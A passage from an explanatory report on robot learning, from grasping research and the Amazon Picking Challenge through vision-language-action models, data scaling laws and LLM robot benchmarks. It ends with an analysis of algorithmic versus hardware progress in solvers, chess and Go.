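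Small design choices also had large effects. In a separate test on the recorded data, the success rate rose from 53% to 70% when the network received the gripper's height and whether it was open. QT-Opt's advantage over the older method nearly disappeared when the robots had to empty a bin, because the last few objects were small and often stuck in corners that the gripper could not reach. With 30 attempts per bin, QT-Opt succeeded in 76% of attempts and the older method in 72%.

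### Synthetic grasps from the old theory

Mahler and colleagues avoided the months of robot time by creating their training data in simulation. They placed 1,500 3D models of objects on a simulated table and generated 6.7 million depth images, in which each pixel records a distance. The team used the older force analysis to label every grasp as good or bad, allowing for errors in the object's position, the gripper's position and the friction. They then trained a network with about 18 million adjustable numbers to predict the label from the image alone.

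This removed the old theory's main weakness. Force analysis needs the exact shape of an object, which is always available in a simulator but rarely available to a robot. The network needs only an image, so the robot no longer has to recognise an object before picking it up. The system succeeded 93% of the time on eight awkwardly shaped objects from its training set. It planned a grasp in 0.8 seconds, three times faster than looking up stored grasps. In tests on 40 unfamiliar household objects, only one of the 69 grasps it rated as reliable failed.

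These tests used one object at a time, so the numbers are not comparable with Google's results from crowded bins. But they show that earlier robotics research remained useful after deep learning arrived, because the network, which came from computer vision, was trained on data that drew on decades of work on contact forces.

### The Amazon Picking Challenge

Amazon's contest was a harsher test, because a complete robot had to work live. In 2015, 26 teams each had 20 minutes to take 12 products from a warehouse shelf. The teams knew all 25 possible products in advance. Together they picked 36 correct items out of a possible 312, and half the teams scored nothing.

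Three years after the ImageNet result, teams in the contest had barely begun to use deep learning. Correll and colleagues list recognition by colour, by image features and by 3D shape among the teams' methods, but no neural networks. The winners, from the Technical University of Berlin, used a suction gripper to pick ten correct items and one wrong one. Suction needs only one good patch of surface instead of the two well-aligned patches that two fingers need, so it avoids most of the problem that force analysis tries to solve. Eight of the nine teams that reported using suction scored points, compared with only five of the other teams.

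Many of the failures had little to do with intelligence. One team's robot wound its vacuum hose around its own arm, and another team taped an umbrella to its robot to keep ceiling lights out of its cameras. The best robot handled about 30 items an hour and failed 16% of the time, while a person sorts about 400 an hour with very few mistakes.

A Dutch team from Delft won the 2016 Amazon Picking Challenge with software that used deep learning to recognise the products. Its robot picked 9 of 12 items, one fewer than the previous winner, but from fuller bins. The average picking score of the ten best teams rose by 38%, according to *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016). The 2017 winner, Cartman, was a low-cost machine that moved its gripper along straight rails, so winning evidently did not require an expensive arm.

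### OpenAI's robot hand

Suction cups and two-fingered grippers can pick objects up but can hardly turn them. OpenAI worked on the harder problem of turning objects with the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a commercial robot hand about as complicated as a human one. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) describes how 20 pairs of artificial tendons move its 24 joints. The hand had touch sensors, but the team relied on cameras and a system that tracked the fingertips.

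In 2018, a policy trained in simulation controlled a robot hand that turned a block to one requested position after another, typically reaching 13 in a row before it failed. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, reran the policy after changing the hand and the rest of the equipment, and it typically reached only two. Their new method automatically widened the range of simulated conditions as the policy improved. Policies trained this way typically reached 11.5 positions in a row, compared with one for policies trained on hand-picked ranges with the same training time and computing power. With much longer training, the new method typically reached 42.

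They then gave the hand a Rubik's cube. An existing program, the Kociemba solver, worked out which faces to turn, so the neural network only had to control the fingers. Each success rate in the table comes from ten trials.

| Training | How the system sensed the cube's faces | 15 face rotations | 26 face rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked conditions, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 0% | 0% |
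| Automatic widening, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic widening, several months | Sensors inside the cube | 60% | 20% |
| Automatic widening, several months | Cameras only | 20% | 0% |

Almost every scrambled cube needs fewer than 26 rotations, so the last column is close to the worst case. The hand had to complete 43 steps in a row, including flips of the whole cube. A 20% chance of completing all of them corresponds to about 96% reliability per step. To finish 95% of the time, the hand could fail only about once in 840 steps, roughly thirty times less often than it did.

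Both the new method and a huge amount of computing were necessary. Training used 64 graphics processors and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each, and produced about 13,000 years of simulated experience. That is about 140,000 times the 34 days that ANYmal later needed to learn to walk over rough ground, although the 13,000 years include months of changes to the simulator and the network. The physical hand also needed work, and the team and the hand's manufacturer made the finger tendons last five to ten times longer.

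### Why OpenAI closed its robotics team

OpenAI decided in October 2020 to stop its robotics research, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*. Co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who had led the team, revealed the decision on a podcast in June 2021.

Zaremba's main reason was a lack of data. In *What could make AI conscious?*, he says the team had expected to go very far with reinforcement learning and data the system generated itself. By 2021 he thought that pretraining, which means first training a model on a huge general collection such as internet text, was about a hundred times cheaper for the same gain in intelligence, but robotics had no such collection. He also expected robots to need very large video models, which would be expensive to train and hard to run fast enough to control a robot.

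The project was short of data despite its 13,000 years of experience, because all of that experience came from one simulated hand with one cube. The policy learned nothing from it about mugs or shoelaces. Zaremba said that if he were running a robotics company, he would hire many people, collect a million recorded movements and train a model to copy them.

The closure is weak evidence that the approach had failed. Zaremba still believed in it and said that a robotics company would probably have continued, but OpenAI wanted to build general AI, and language offered faster progress for the same money. Other groups kept working on robot hands. *From Simple to Complex Skills* (2025) cites two successors from 2023, DeXtreme and Visual Dexterity. Visual Dexterity could turn objects with new and complicated shapes.

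### From the vision result to the warehouse

The 2012 method took about three and a half years to reach Google's robot arms and almost four to reach the winner of Amazon's contest. By January 2020, a little over seven years after the ImageNet contest, a robot in a warehouse near Berlin was sorting electrical parts with learned software from Covariant. Pieter Abbeel of the Berkeley towel-folding group had co-founded the company. Other companies were trying out similar systems by then, so commercial use may have begun earlier.

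The delay was shorter than the one between Stanley and public driverless taxis, partly because a failed grasp usually wastes only a few seconds. If a robot succeeds 96% of the time and its failures are independent, a second try raises the figure to 99.8%. In practice, failures are not independent, since an object stuck in a corner is still there on the second try. A warehouse also has people nearby who can handle the few items a robot can't pick.

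Current warehouse robots still depend on that help. Amazon's Vulcan, presented in May 2025, uses touch sensors as well as cameras to take items from crowded fabric shelves and put them back. Amazon said Vulcan could handle about three quarters of the kinds of items in its warehouses, at roughly the speed of its workers, and that it calls a person for the rest. The 2015 contest robots picked from far emptier shelves and were more than ten times slower than people.

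Hands with several fingers are much less advanced, and general-purpose robots still struggle with Hausman's Coke can. *Physical AI* (2026), an October survey from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has separate sections on learning from human hands, transferring skills between different robot hands and finding out when touch helps. The first two are ways to get more data for each hand, addressing the shortage Zaremba described five years earlier.

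## General-purpose robot models trained on large datasets

In 2021 Zaremba said that a robotics company should collect a million recorded movements and train a model to copy them. By the end of 2022 Google had done this on a smaller scale. *RT-1* (Brohan, Brown et al., 2022) describes how people steered 13 robots through kitchen chores for 17 months and recorded about 130,000 demonstrations. One network learned to follow more than 700 instructions, such as opening a drawer or standing a bottle upright. It succeeded in 97% of trials with instructions from its training and in 76% with new ones.

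RT-1 was limited to what its demonstrations contained. Its successor RT-2, from July 2023, started from a network already trained on images and text from the web. When told to pick up the extinct animal, a robot running RT-2 picked up a toy dinosaur, although nobody had demonstrated that instruction.

### How a vision-language-action model works

RT-2 is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Engineers build and run one as follows:

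1. They take a network that somebody has already trained on web images and text. It learned by predicting text, such as the answer to a question about a photograph.
2. They collect demonstrations, each with an instruction, camera images and the robot's movement at every moment.
3. They continue the training on these demonstrations, so the network learns to predict movements as well as words. RT-2's developers kept web examples in the mix so that it would not lose its general knowledge.
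4. On the robot, the network receives the current images and the instruction and outputs one or more movements. The robot carries them out, and the network receives new images.

RT-2 outputs movements as tokens, the pieces of text that a language model normally produces. It divides the range of each movement into 256 numbered steps. If the gripper can move up to 10 centimetres either way, a step is about 0.8 millimetres, and a move of 3.2 centimetres to the right becomes step 168. Eight such numbers make one command. This method needs almost no change to the network, but the network produces tokens one at a time. The largest version of RT-2, with 55 billion adjustable numbers, managed only one to three commands a second.

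Many later models use diffusion or flow matching, two methods from image generation that turn random numbers into a movement over several steps. In flow matching, the training program mixes a recorded movement a with random noise ε:

xₜ = t·a + (1 − t)·ε

Here t is a random number between 0 and 1. The network receives this mixture along with the images and the instruction, and learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the movement. On the robot, the program starts from pure noise and takes, for example, ten steps in the predicted direction v:

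xₜ₊₀.₁ = xₜ + 0.1·v

Diffusion works similarly, except that the network usually learns to predict the noise.

Starting from random noise helps the network copy people who did the same task in different ways. Suppose half the demonstrators moved the gripper 10 centimetres to the left of a vase and half moved it 10 centimetres to the right. A network that predicts the average movement would send the gripper straight into the vase. With flow matching, the starting noise determines the side, so the network produces a movement close to one of the two that people made. Predicting movements as tokens also avoids the problem, because the network can give each side a 50% probability.

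Nearly all the components of these models came from outside robotics. The transformer, the network design they all use, came from machine translation, and pretraining on web data came from language and vision research. Roboticists worked out how to record movements and encode them for the network.

Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, measured how much training on web data helped a robot model. A 5-billion-parameter version succeeded in 44% of trials with unfamiliar objects and surroundings. A model with the same design and robot demonstrations, but no web training, succeeded in 9%. A web-trained version eleven times larger reached 63%. The web data therefore accounted for much of the model's success. Like the drone motors in walking robots, it was a cheap input that a larger industry had already produced for other purposes.

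### Pooled recordings and cheaper arms

In October 2023, a little over two years after Zaremba's remark, Google DeepMind and its academic partners released Open X-Embodiment, a dataset of over a million recorded movements from 22 kinds of robot. The recordings came from dozens of laboratories rather than one company. In laboratories with little data of their own, a version of RT-1 trained on the dataset succeeded about 50% more often than the methods those laboratories had developed for their own robots. In laboratories that already had a lot of data, only a much larger network improved when trained on the pooled data.

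Ji, Polavaram and colleagues (2025) point out in *OXE-AugE* that four types of robot supply more than 85% of the collection's real recordings, and that models trained on it still need extra training for a new robot, even one that looks similar. To add variety without recording anything new, their program cuts the robot out of each video frame, fills in the background and inserts a simulated picture of a different arm making the same movement. This produced over 4 million edited recordings. Further training on them raised the success rates of two existing models by 24 to 45% on real combinations of arm and gripper that were new to the models.

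Cheap equipment also made it easier to record demonstrations. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) presented ALOHA, a system that cost under $20,000, a twentieth of the price of a PR2 robot. The operator moves two small arms by hand, and two larger arms copy their movements.

ALOHA came with ACT, the popular algorithm that LeRobot later included. ACT predicts a series of movements at once. If a network predicts one movement at a time, a ten-second task at 50 movements a second requires 500 predictions, and each small error puts the robot in a position slightly less like those in the demonstrations. Predicting 100 movements at a time reduces the number of predictions to five. In one comparison, this change raised the average success rate from 1% to 44%. The breakthrough came from within robotics and required no change to the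 arms or the demonstrations.

Physical Intelligence, which Hausman co-founded, combined these ideas. Its first model, π0 (October 2024), joined an open image-and-text network from Google to a smaller network that produces 50 movements at a time by flow matching. The company trained it on about 10,000 hours of recordings from seven robot set-ups. The training data for π0.5 (April 2025) included recordings from about 100 homes, and the model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes outside that data. For π*0.6 (November 2025), the company added reinforcement learning from the robot's own attempts and from human corrections. It reported that this more than doubled the number of times per hour the robot could complete some of the hardest tasks. The series improved first through a new way of producing movements, then through more varied data, then through a new training method.

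Google continued this line of models in March 2025 with Gemini Robotics, which added physical movement to the outputs of its general model Gemini 2.0, according to Google's *Gemini Robotics を発表、AI を物理世界へ*. That September, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that version 1.5 could perform tasks on Apollo, a humanoid from Apptronik, that had been recorded only on the ALOHA 2 robot. But when version 2 came out in July 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) still called it "incredibly difficult" to move learned skills from one robot body to another.

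Google DeepMind's own success rates for Gemini Robotics 2 varied widely by task. Using five-fingered hands, Apollo succeeded in 92% of trials at unscrewing a light bulb, 36% at screwing one in and 32% at using a dustpan, according to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. The two bulb tasks involve the same hand and bulb, but screwing a bulb in also requires lining up the thread.

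### The scaling-law formula

If more data reliably improves these models, a company can estimate in advance how much it needs. A scaling law is a fitted formula for this relationship:

E(N) = E∞ + A·N^(−α)

E is the error, N is the amount of data, and E∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. A and α are constants that researchers fit to their results. A larger α means the error falls faster as data grows.

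In *The Curse of Precision*, for example, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to push a square peg into a hole with 10 millimetres of clearance. With E∞ set to zero, their fit gives a failure rate of about 33.8·N^(−0.72). That is 39% after 500 demonstrations, 23% after 1,000 and 14% after 2,000, so each doubling removes about 39% of the failures. Reaching 10% takes about 3,300 demonstrations, and reaching 1% takes nearly 80,000. The failure rate of Levine's rows of arms followed a similar curve but fell more slowly, with α at about 0.5.

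This would make progress in robotics predictable, as the steady view expects, but progress would depend on the cost of data rather than the cost of processors.

### The evidence that data helps

Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, looked for such curves in 327 research papers. They found that robot models improve with more data, larger networks and more computing power, roughly as the formula predicts, and that performance improves faster on robot tasks than on language tasks. The survey is usefully broad, but the papers used different robots and measures of success. Researchers are also less likely to publish results for a larger model that did worse, which would make the gains from scaling look larger than they are.

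For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran over 15,000 trials on real robots, varying the number of places, objects and demonstrations separately. Success in new places rose with the number of different places and objects in the training data, but more demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. This implies that 50 demonstrations in each of 32 rooms are far more useful than 1,600 in one room. Policies for two tasks, trained on data that four people collected in an afternoon, succeeded about 90% of the time in new places with new objects. Each policy did only one task, so the experiment gives little indication of how much data a general household robot would need.

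In November 2025, the company Generalist AI announced that it had trained a model on 270,000 hours of real manipulation data and was adding 10,000 hours a week. It also reported a scaling law for how accurately the model predicts the next recorded movement. Xu and colleagues found, as Lin's group had earlier, that this accuracy does not reliably indicate whether the robot completes its task. The scaling law is therefore good evidence that more data helps the model copy movements, but weaker evidence that it helps the robot succeed more often.

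The Toyota Research Institute ran the most careful trials. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2026) compared policies pretrained on about 1,700 hours of data with policies trained on a single task. About 1,800 trials were run on real robots in random order, by people who did not know which policy was in control. Otherwise, whoever set out the objects could easily have made a trial a little harder or easier for one policy. The pretrained policies needed a third to a fifth as much data to learn a new task equally well.

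Pretraining can also help robots learn from human demonstrations. Ai and colleagues cite research in which these demonstrations helped robots more after broad pretraining on robot data, so one kind of data can make another more useful.

### Why precision needs so much data

Most of these studies asked how well a robot copes with new places and objects. Xu and colleagues held the task fixed and made it more exact. They trained more than 100 policies in simulation with a single algorithm and varied the clearance around the peg. For a 90% success rate, their results fit

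log₂N = 28.62/(P − 2.35) + 7.42

where P is the clearance in millimetres and N the number of demonstrations. As P approaches 2.35, the required data grows without limit.

| Clearance | Demonstrations for 90% success |
|---|---|
| 10 mm | 2,300 |
| 7 mm | 12,000 |
| 5 mm | 305,000 |
| 4 mm | 29 million |

The first row is lower than the 3,300 in the earlier example because this formula fits all the clearances at once. The last two rows are long extrapolations, since typical training sets contained a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations. Still, reducing the clearance by a millimetre requires almost no extra data at one end of the table and nearly a hundred times as much data at the other.

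The limit of 2.35 millimetres depends on the whole system. It rose to 3.85 millimetres without the camera on the arm's wrist. It fell to 1.27 millimetres when the demonstrations showed a single direct insertion, without the small corrections that a more cautious demonstrator made at the edge of the hole. The direct demonstrator succeeded only about half the time at 5 millimetres, against 98% for the cautious one, but Xu and colleagues kept only its successful examples. By their formula, the system can learn the task at a clearance of 3.5 millimetres with a wrist camera, but no number of demonstrations would be enough without one.

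Computing power mattered too. On a task of rolling a ball to a target, a small network barely improved with more data, while a larger one followed the scaling law closely. All these results come from simulation, and the numbers will differ on a real arm.

### Goldberg's 100,000-year gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, thinks robots are too far behind language models to catch up by collecting recordings. In *Good Old-Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000-Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), he estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. A person reading 240 words a minute without sleep would read 12.6 trillion words in that time.

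Generalist's 270,000 hours of data amount to 31 years, about 1/3,200 of a 100,000-year dataset. Collecting 10,000 hours a week, the company would need around 1,700 years to reach that size. If its dataset doubled every year, it would need about 12 years.

Robots have no ready-made collection of data like the web to learn from. They must also handle many combinations of physical conditions, as Nie, Liu and Wang point out in *Teach and Grow* (2026). Ten objects, ten kinds of lighting and ten tables make a thousand combinations, and a robot that has practised with each object, light and table separately may still fail at a particular combination.

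Goldberg's remedy is to use conventional engineering (geometry, physics and hand-written control) to make a robot good enough to sell for one job. The robot then collects data while customers pay for its work. Waymo's taxis do this, as do the parcel-sorting robots of Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded. The plan addresses Pathak's problem of starting a data flywheel, because customers have a reason to buy the first robots. But the data may be narrow, since sorting parcels produces no examples of other tasks, such as handling dirty dishes. Goldberg does not reject large datasets, and he is part of the Berkeley group that painted new arms into old videos.

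People who expect data to suffice reply that the comparison is too strict. A vision-language-action model has already learned about objects and words from the web, so it may need robot data only for the physical part. They also count other sources, such as simulation and videos of people at work. Ai and colleagues cite a 2026 report by the company Dyna Robotics, whose title refers to a "1-million-hour scaling law", as evidence that more pretraining on human video improves a robot's performance after it has trained on its own data. A million hours is 114 years, and Goldberg's figure is almost 900 times that.

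The 100,000-year figure is best read as a warning that collecting enough data could be expensive. Nobody knows how many hours of data a general-purpose robot needs, and an hour of reading isn't equivalent to an hour of handling objects. But the precision results suggest that collecting more of the same data is a poor plan for precise work, where a better camera or a conventional controller may help more than another million recordings.

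### Brooks's objection about touch

Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks companies are collecting the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argued that human skill with objects depends on touch, which videos of people at work do not record. The skin of one hand contains about 17,000 touch sensors. In an experiment he describes, a person with good eyesight but numbed fingertips took about four times as long as usual to pick up and light a match.

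Brooks also disputes the usual lesson from deep learning, arguing that networks for speech and images succeeded partly because engineers had spent decades learning to capture sound and pictures in a useful form. No comparable tradition exists for touch, and more video would not make up for that.

A test by another roboticist, Benjie Holson, produced evidence against this objection. In 2025 Holson published a list of 15 household challenges meant to be beyond current methods, and Physical Intelligence completed 11 within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. Holson had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensing, but the company's robots had none and learned from cameras and hundreds of demonstrations per task. He told the magazine he had "wildly underestimated" what vision and simple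 grippers could do.

The result refutes a strong version of the objection but not a weaker one. The operators who steered those robots through the key task could not feel the key, so their demonstrations show that the task does not require touch. But tasks the operators cannot do never enter the dataset, so a robot that learns only by copying cannot learn them, however many hours the company records.

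Google DeepMind has since begun to add the missing touch data. It trained Gemini Robotics 2.5 partly on a Chinese dataset with 5,000 hours of manipulation, including touch, in a form that several kinds of robot can share, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026). Brooks could see this as a concession to his argument, although nobody has published how much the touch data contributed.

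### What companies report from factories and warehouses

Google DeepMind announced version 2.5 on November 10, 2026, with a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apollo robots took loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in trays in the order each vehicle needed. They succeeded 96% of the time, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026).

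Google's arms with QT-Opt also reached 96% in 2018, but in a laboratory and with any object they could lift. The factory job is harder because each part has to go in the right place, but it is also much narrower, and the robots had a few weeks of additional training for it. If the factory's 96% refers to single parts, a robot would fill a ten-part tray without a mistake about two times in three, although Apollo noticed and filled some gaps by itself.

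Kanishka Rao, a director at Google DeepMind, said the remaining 4% would be difficult, and Parada, also at Google DeepMind, said developers have to choose between top accuracy at a few tasks and competence at many, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. The model also runs on remote servers, which delays its commands.

In May 2026, Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, ran a ten-hour contest between its robots and its interns, choosing the task and counting the results itself. Each side had to find the barcode on a parcel and place the parcel on a conveyor belt with the barcode facing down. The interns sorted 12,926 parcels and the robots 12,757, according to InfoCity's *Человекоподобные роботы Figure AI отработали более суток в режиме непрерывной автономности* (2026). The interns took 50 minutes of breaks. If nobody covered for them, they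 worked about 10% faster than the robots, which nearly matched their total by not stopping.

Independent tests that cover many tasks give lower success rates. RoboChallenge runs models on real robots at 30 everyday tasks, such as placing objects and using tools. In January 2026 the leader was Spirit v1.5, an open model from a Chinese start-up, which succeeded 50.33% of the time, according to Xinhua's *Chinese AI startup tops global embodied intelligence benchmark* (2026). It had overtaken π0.5 and was the only model above 50%. The gap between 50% and 96% is mostly because the first figure covers thirty tasks and the second covers one. General-purpose models have not yet changed most factory floors. Epoch AI notes that the large majority of industrial robots still follow scripts or a human operator.

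### Language models at the controls

In 2026 some of the strongest results came from models that no one had trained for robots. In 2022 Google used a language model to break a request into steps for a robot, but a separate program had to carry them out. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can itself specify the gripper's positions, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*.

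Nvidia tested Astra on 120 simulated tasks without any training on robot data. Astra succeeded in 74.8% when it could write and run its own code, and in 66.3% when it issued movements directly. The best specialised model on the public ranking scored 51.0%, Nvidia's own model scored 36.8% and π0.5 scored 28.0%, according to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026). Nvidia is unlikely to have skewed the test in Astra's favour, since its own model was among those Astra beat.

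But each success cost about $36 with code and about $2 with direct control. Direct control took an average of 18.6 seconds per decision, while the specialised models take milliseconds.

Rankings like this depend heavily on the choice of tasks. On another simulated test, RoboDojo, Astra briefly had the highest average because it did very well at tasks that require knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number. It did poorly at tasks that require precision, such as putting tubes in a rack, where specialised models were better. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* concludes that adding a couple of tasks that require precision could have put another model first.

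The testing firm Artificial Analysis published a harder trial on November 25. Nine language models each wrote code to direct a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with three-fingered hands, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Each model had five practice runs per task and was then tested in rooms it had not seen. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks and scored 71.0 out of 100 with partial credit, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at 57.5, as Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*.

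All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse. None put any laundry into the washing machine, and they placed five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot pressed it between its palms without using its fingers. Navigation was easy and household handling was hard in 2010 as well, when the PR2 groups started work.

Robots' Last Exam, which first published results on November 28, tested AI models on whole jobs, such as preparing a drink in a café. Claude Fable 5.2 finished 5 of 16 jobs using two free-floating grippers and a movable camera. None of the nine models tested finished a job when they had to use a simulated robot with a real robot's arms and joint limits, according to *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot làm trọn vẹn công việc*. The same models did far better on short, separate tasks, and the best completed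 46 of 80. At that success rate, a job of five independent steps would succeed about 6% of the time.

These failures do not all come from the models. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they have to drive a robot's joints themselves, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a trained controller. The group Robocurve kept Astra and the physical robot arms the same and changed only the control software, so that Astra could adjust speeds and send several commands at once. The task was to stand three bottles upright. Laurente-Ticong gives the results for ten attempts with each version:

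| | Original controls | Modified controls |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Model cost per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

Ten attempts is a small sample, but a thirteenfold fall in cost with the same model and robot is unlikely to be luck. Astra's speed came from ordinary software engineering rather than changes to its weights.

In Samuel Greengard's *Can LLMs Make Robots Smarter?*, Brooks had dismissed the approach, saying that language "is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way". The hands in the laundry test are evidence for his view. The Nvidia result is evidence against it, since specialised models with thousands of hours of robot data did worse at arranging and stacking objects, which suggests that the problem is not easy.

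OpenAI's plans assume that Brooks is wrong. It closed its first robotics team for lack of data, built a new one in 2024, and merged that team into its general research and product groups in November 2026. The company said that general models had turned out to work directly on robots. It still plans to show its own humanoid, which Sam Altman hopes to do in 2027. Guanya Shi of Carnegie Mellon thinks that robots will still need small specialised models that run on board without a constant network connection, according to unwire.hk. Russ Tedrake, an MIT professor who runs Walden Robotics, said that robotics companies may have an advantage over the AI laboratories because their machines already work in factories and record what happens when they touch things.

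## How much of AI's progress came from better algorithms

Most components of the new robot models came from other fields of AI. Unlike robotics, those fields have long records of results on the same task. Chess programs have had ratings for decades, and researchers have tested language models on the same few collections of text for years. They can use these records to estimate how much of the improvement came from more computing and how much from better methods.

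### Effective compute

The usual accounting treats a better algorithm as extra hardware. A method that reaches the same result with half the calculations is worth as much as a computer twice as fast. This gives

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Physical compute is the number of calculations a program performs. Algorithmic efficiency is how many times as many calculations an older reference method would need for the same result. This accounting method assumes that a program's ability depends only on the product of the two.

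Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated both factors for the training of language models between 2014 and 2023. Physical compute grew about a millionfold, and better algorithms were worth another factor of about 22,000, so effective compute grew 22 billion-fold. The factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and the logarithms can divide the credit:

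log₁₀ 1,000,000 + log₁₀ 22,000 = 6.0 + 4.3 = 10.3

Physical compute supplied 6.0 of the 10.3 powers of ten, or 58%, and algorithms supplied 42%.

Cheaper chips account for only part of this 58%. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, it grows about 23-fold in nine years. The remaining factor of about 44,000 came from developers choosing to buy more chips and run them for longer. On that assumption, cheaper chips account for 1.4 of the 10.3 powers of ten and bigger budgets for 4.6.

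### Old programs on new computers

The cleanest way to separate the effects of algorithms and hardware is to pair new versions of one with old versions of the other. In a 2020 experiment described by Ho and colleagues, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider did this with SAT solvers, programs that look for a combination of true and false values satisfying a long list of logical conditions. They ran solvers from 2019 on computers from 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. Both pairings solved about the same number of problems, so two decades of better algorithms had helped about as much as two decades of better hardware.

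Algorithms account for a similar share of the progress in mixed-integer programming, which finds the best plan when some of the choices must be whole numbers, as when a warehouse assigns robots to orders. Between about 2001 and 2020, hardware made these programs 20 times faster and algorithms made them a further 50 times faster, so algorithms contributed 57% of the total speedup on a logarithmic scale. In linear programming, which handles simpler problems, algorithms made programs 9 times faster, or 42% of the speedup on the same scale.

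*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) covers older evidence from SAT solvers, board games, physics simulations, factoring, mixed-integer programming and machine learning. Gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware, or a third to a half of the total. Most came in small steps, and progress was fairly smooth over the years.

Algorithms have probably improved more in some of these fields than is typical. AI Impacts, a research group that later summarized the study, notes that mixed-integer programming attracted attention because it had improved so much. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, looked at more than 100 families of algorithms and found extreme differences in how fast they had improved. For problems with a million items, between 30 and 43% of the families had improved faster than hardware, while many others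 had barely improved. An average across computer science is therefore a poor guide to how much algorithms have improved for any one robotics problem.

### Chess: fewer positions, better moves

Chess programs have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference D between two players:

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

A chess player rated 100 points above an opponent should score 64%, and one rated 400 points above should score 91%. The best programs gained about 50 points a year over four decades by Grace's count, and hardware may have accounted for about half of that. That share is plausible because chess programmers' rule of thumb is that doubling a program's speed adds roughly 50 to 70 points, so a doubling every two years would add 25 to 35 points a year.

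IBM's Deep Blue is the standard example of progress through better hardware. It used 480 custom chess chips to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Later programs won while examining far fewer positions than Deep Blue did.

| Year | Program | Positions per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Deep Blue | 200 million | Beat Kasparov 3.5–2.5 |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz | 8 million | Beat world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2 |
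| 2018 | AlphaZero | 60,000 | Beat the program Stockfish, winning 155 of 1,000 games and losing 6 |

The last row overstates the saving, because AlphaZero ran every position through a large neural network on special chips. Deep Fritz, however, ran on an ordinary PC. In 2020 the astrophysicist Michael Hippke limited a recent version of Stockfish to the number of positions that old computers could examine. He estimated that it would have matched the world champion on a 1994 desktop, which suggests that computers were fast enough three years before Deep Blue and lacked only a better program.

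It is less clear whether anyone could have written that program in 1994. Stockfish's developers test each small change by playing thousands of games on volunteers' computers, which would have taken far too long on the computers of 1994. In 2020 they also added a small neural network, borrowed from Japanese chess programs, to evaluate positions. It evaluated each position more slowly but better, and added 80 to 100 points, about as much as one or two doublings of speed. The network learned from a huge number of positions that earlier versions of the program had scored.

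### Was AlphaGo a jump?

Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, according to Grace. A stone is an extra piece the weaker player gets at the start. In 2013 a program called Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida, a former champion, with a four-stone head start. At that rate, programs would have reached an even game with a player like him around 2017. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016.

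On that measure AlphaGo was about a year early, but its advance looks far more abrupt in the ratings. DeepMind rated AlphaGo on a single machine at 2,890 and the Go program Crazy Stone at 1,929. A version of AlphaGo with 22 times as many graphics processors gained only 250 points, or about 56 per doubling of processors. At that rate, Crazy Stone would have needed about 17 doublings, a factor of over 100,000, to match AlphaGo on a single machine. The difference came mainly from combining convolutional networks, the image-recognition method that robotics groups were adopting at the same time, with a form of search that Go programs already used.

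Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued over this case in written discussions in 2021. Yudkowsky counts AlphaGo as evidence that one good design can surpass a whole field's work. Its successor AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games and, within three days of training, overtook the version that had beaten Lee. Christiano expects a slightly worse system to precede almost every impressive one, at least where a lot of money is at stake. He argues that Go had few researchers and little funding, so a rich company could get ahead by investing much more than anyone before it. In a crowded industry, competitors would already have taken most of the intermediate steps.

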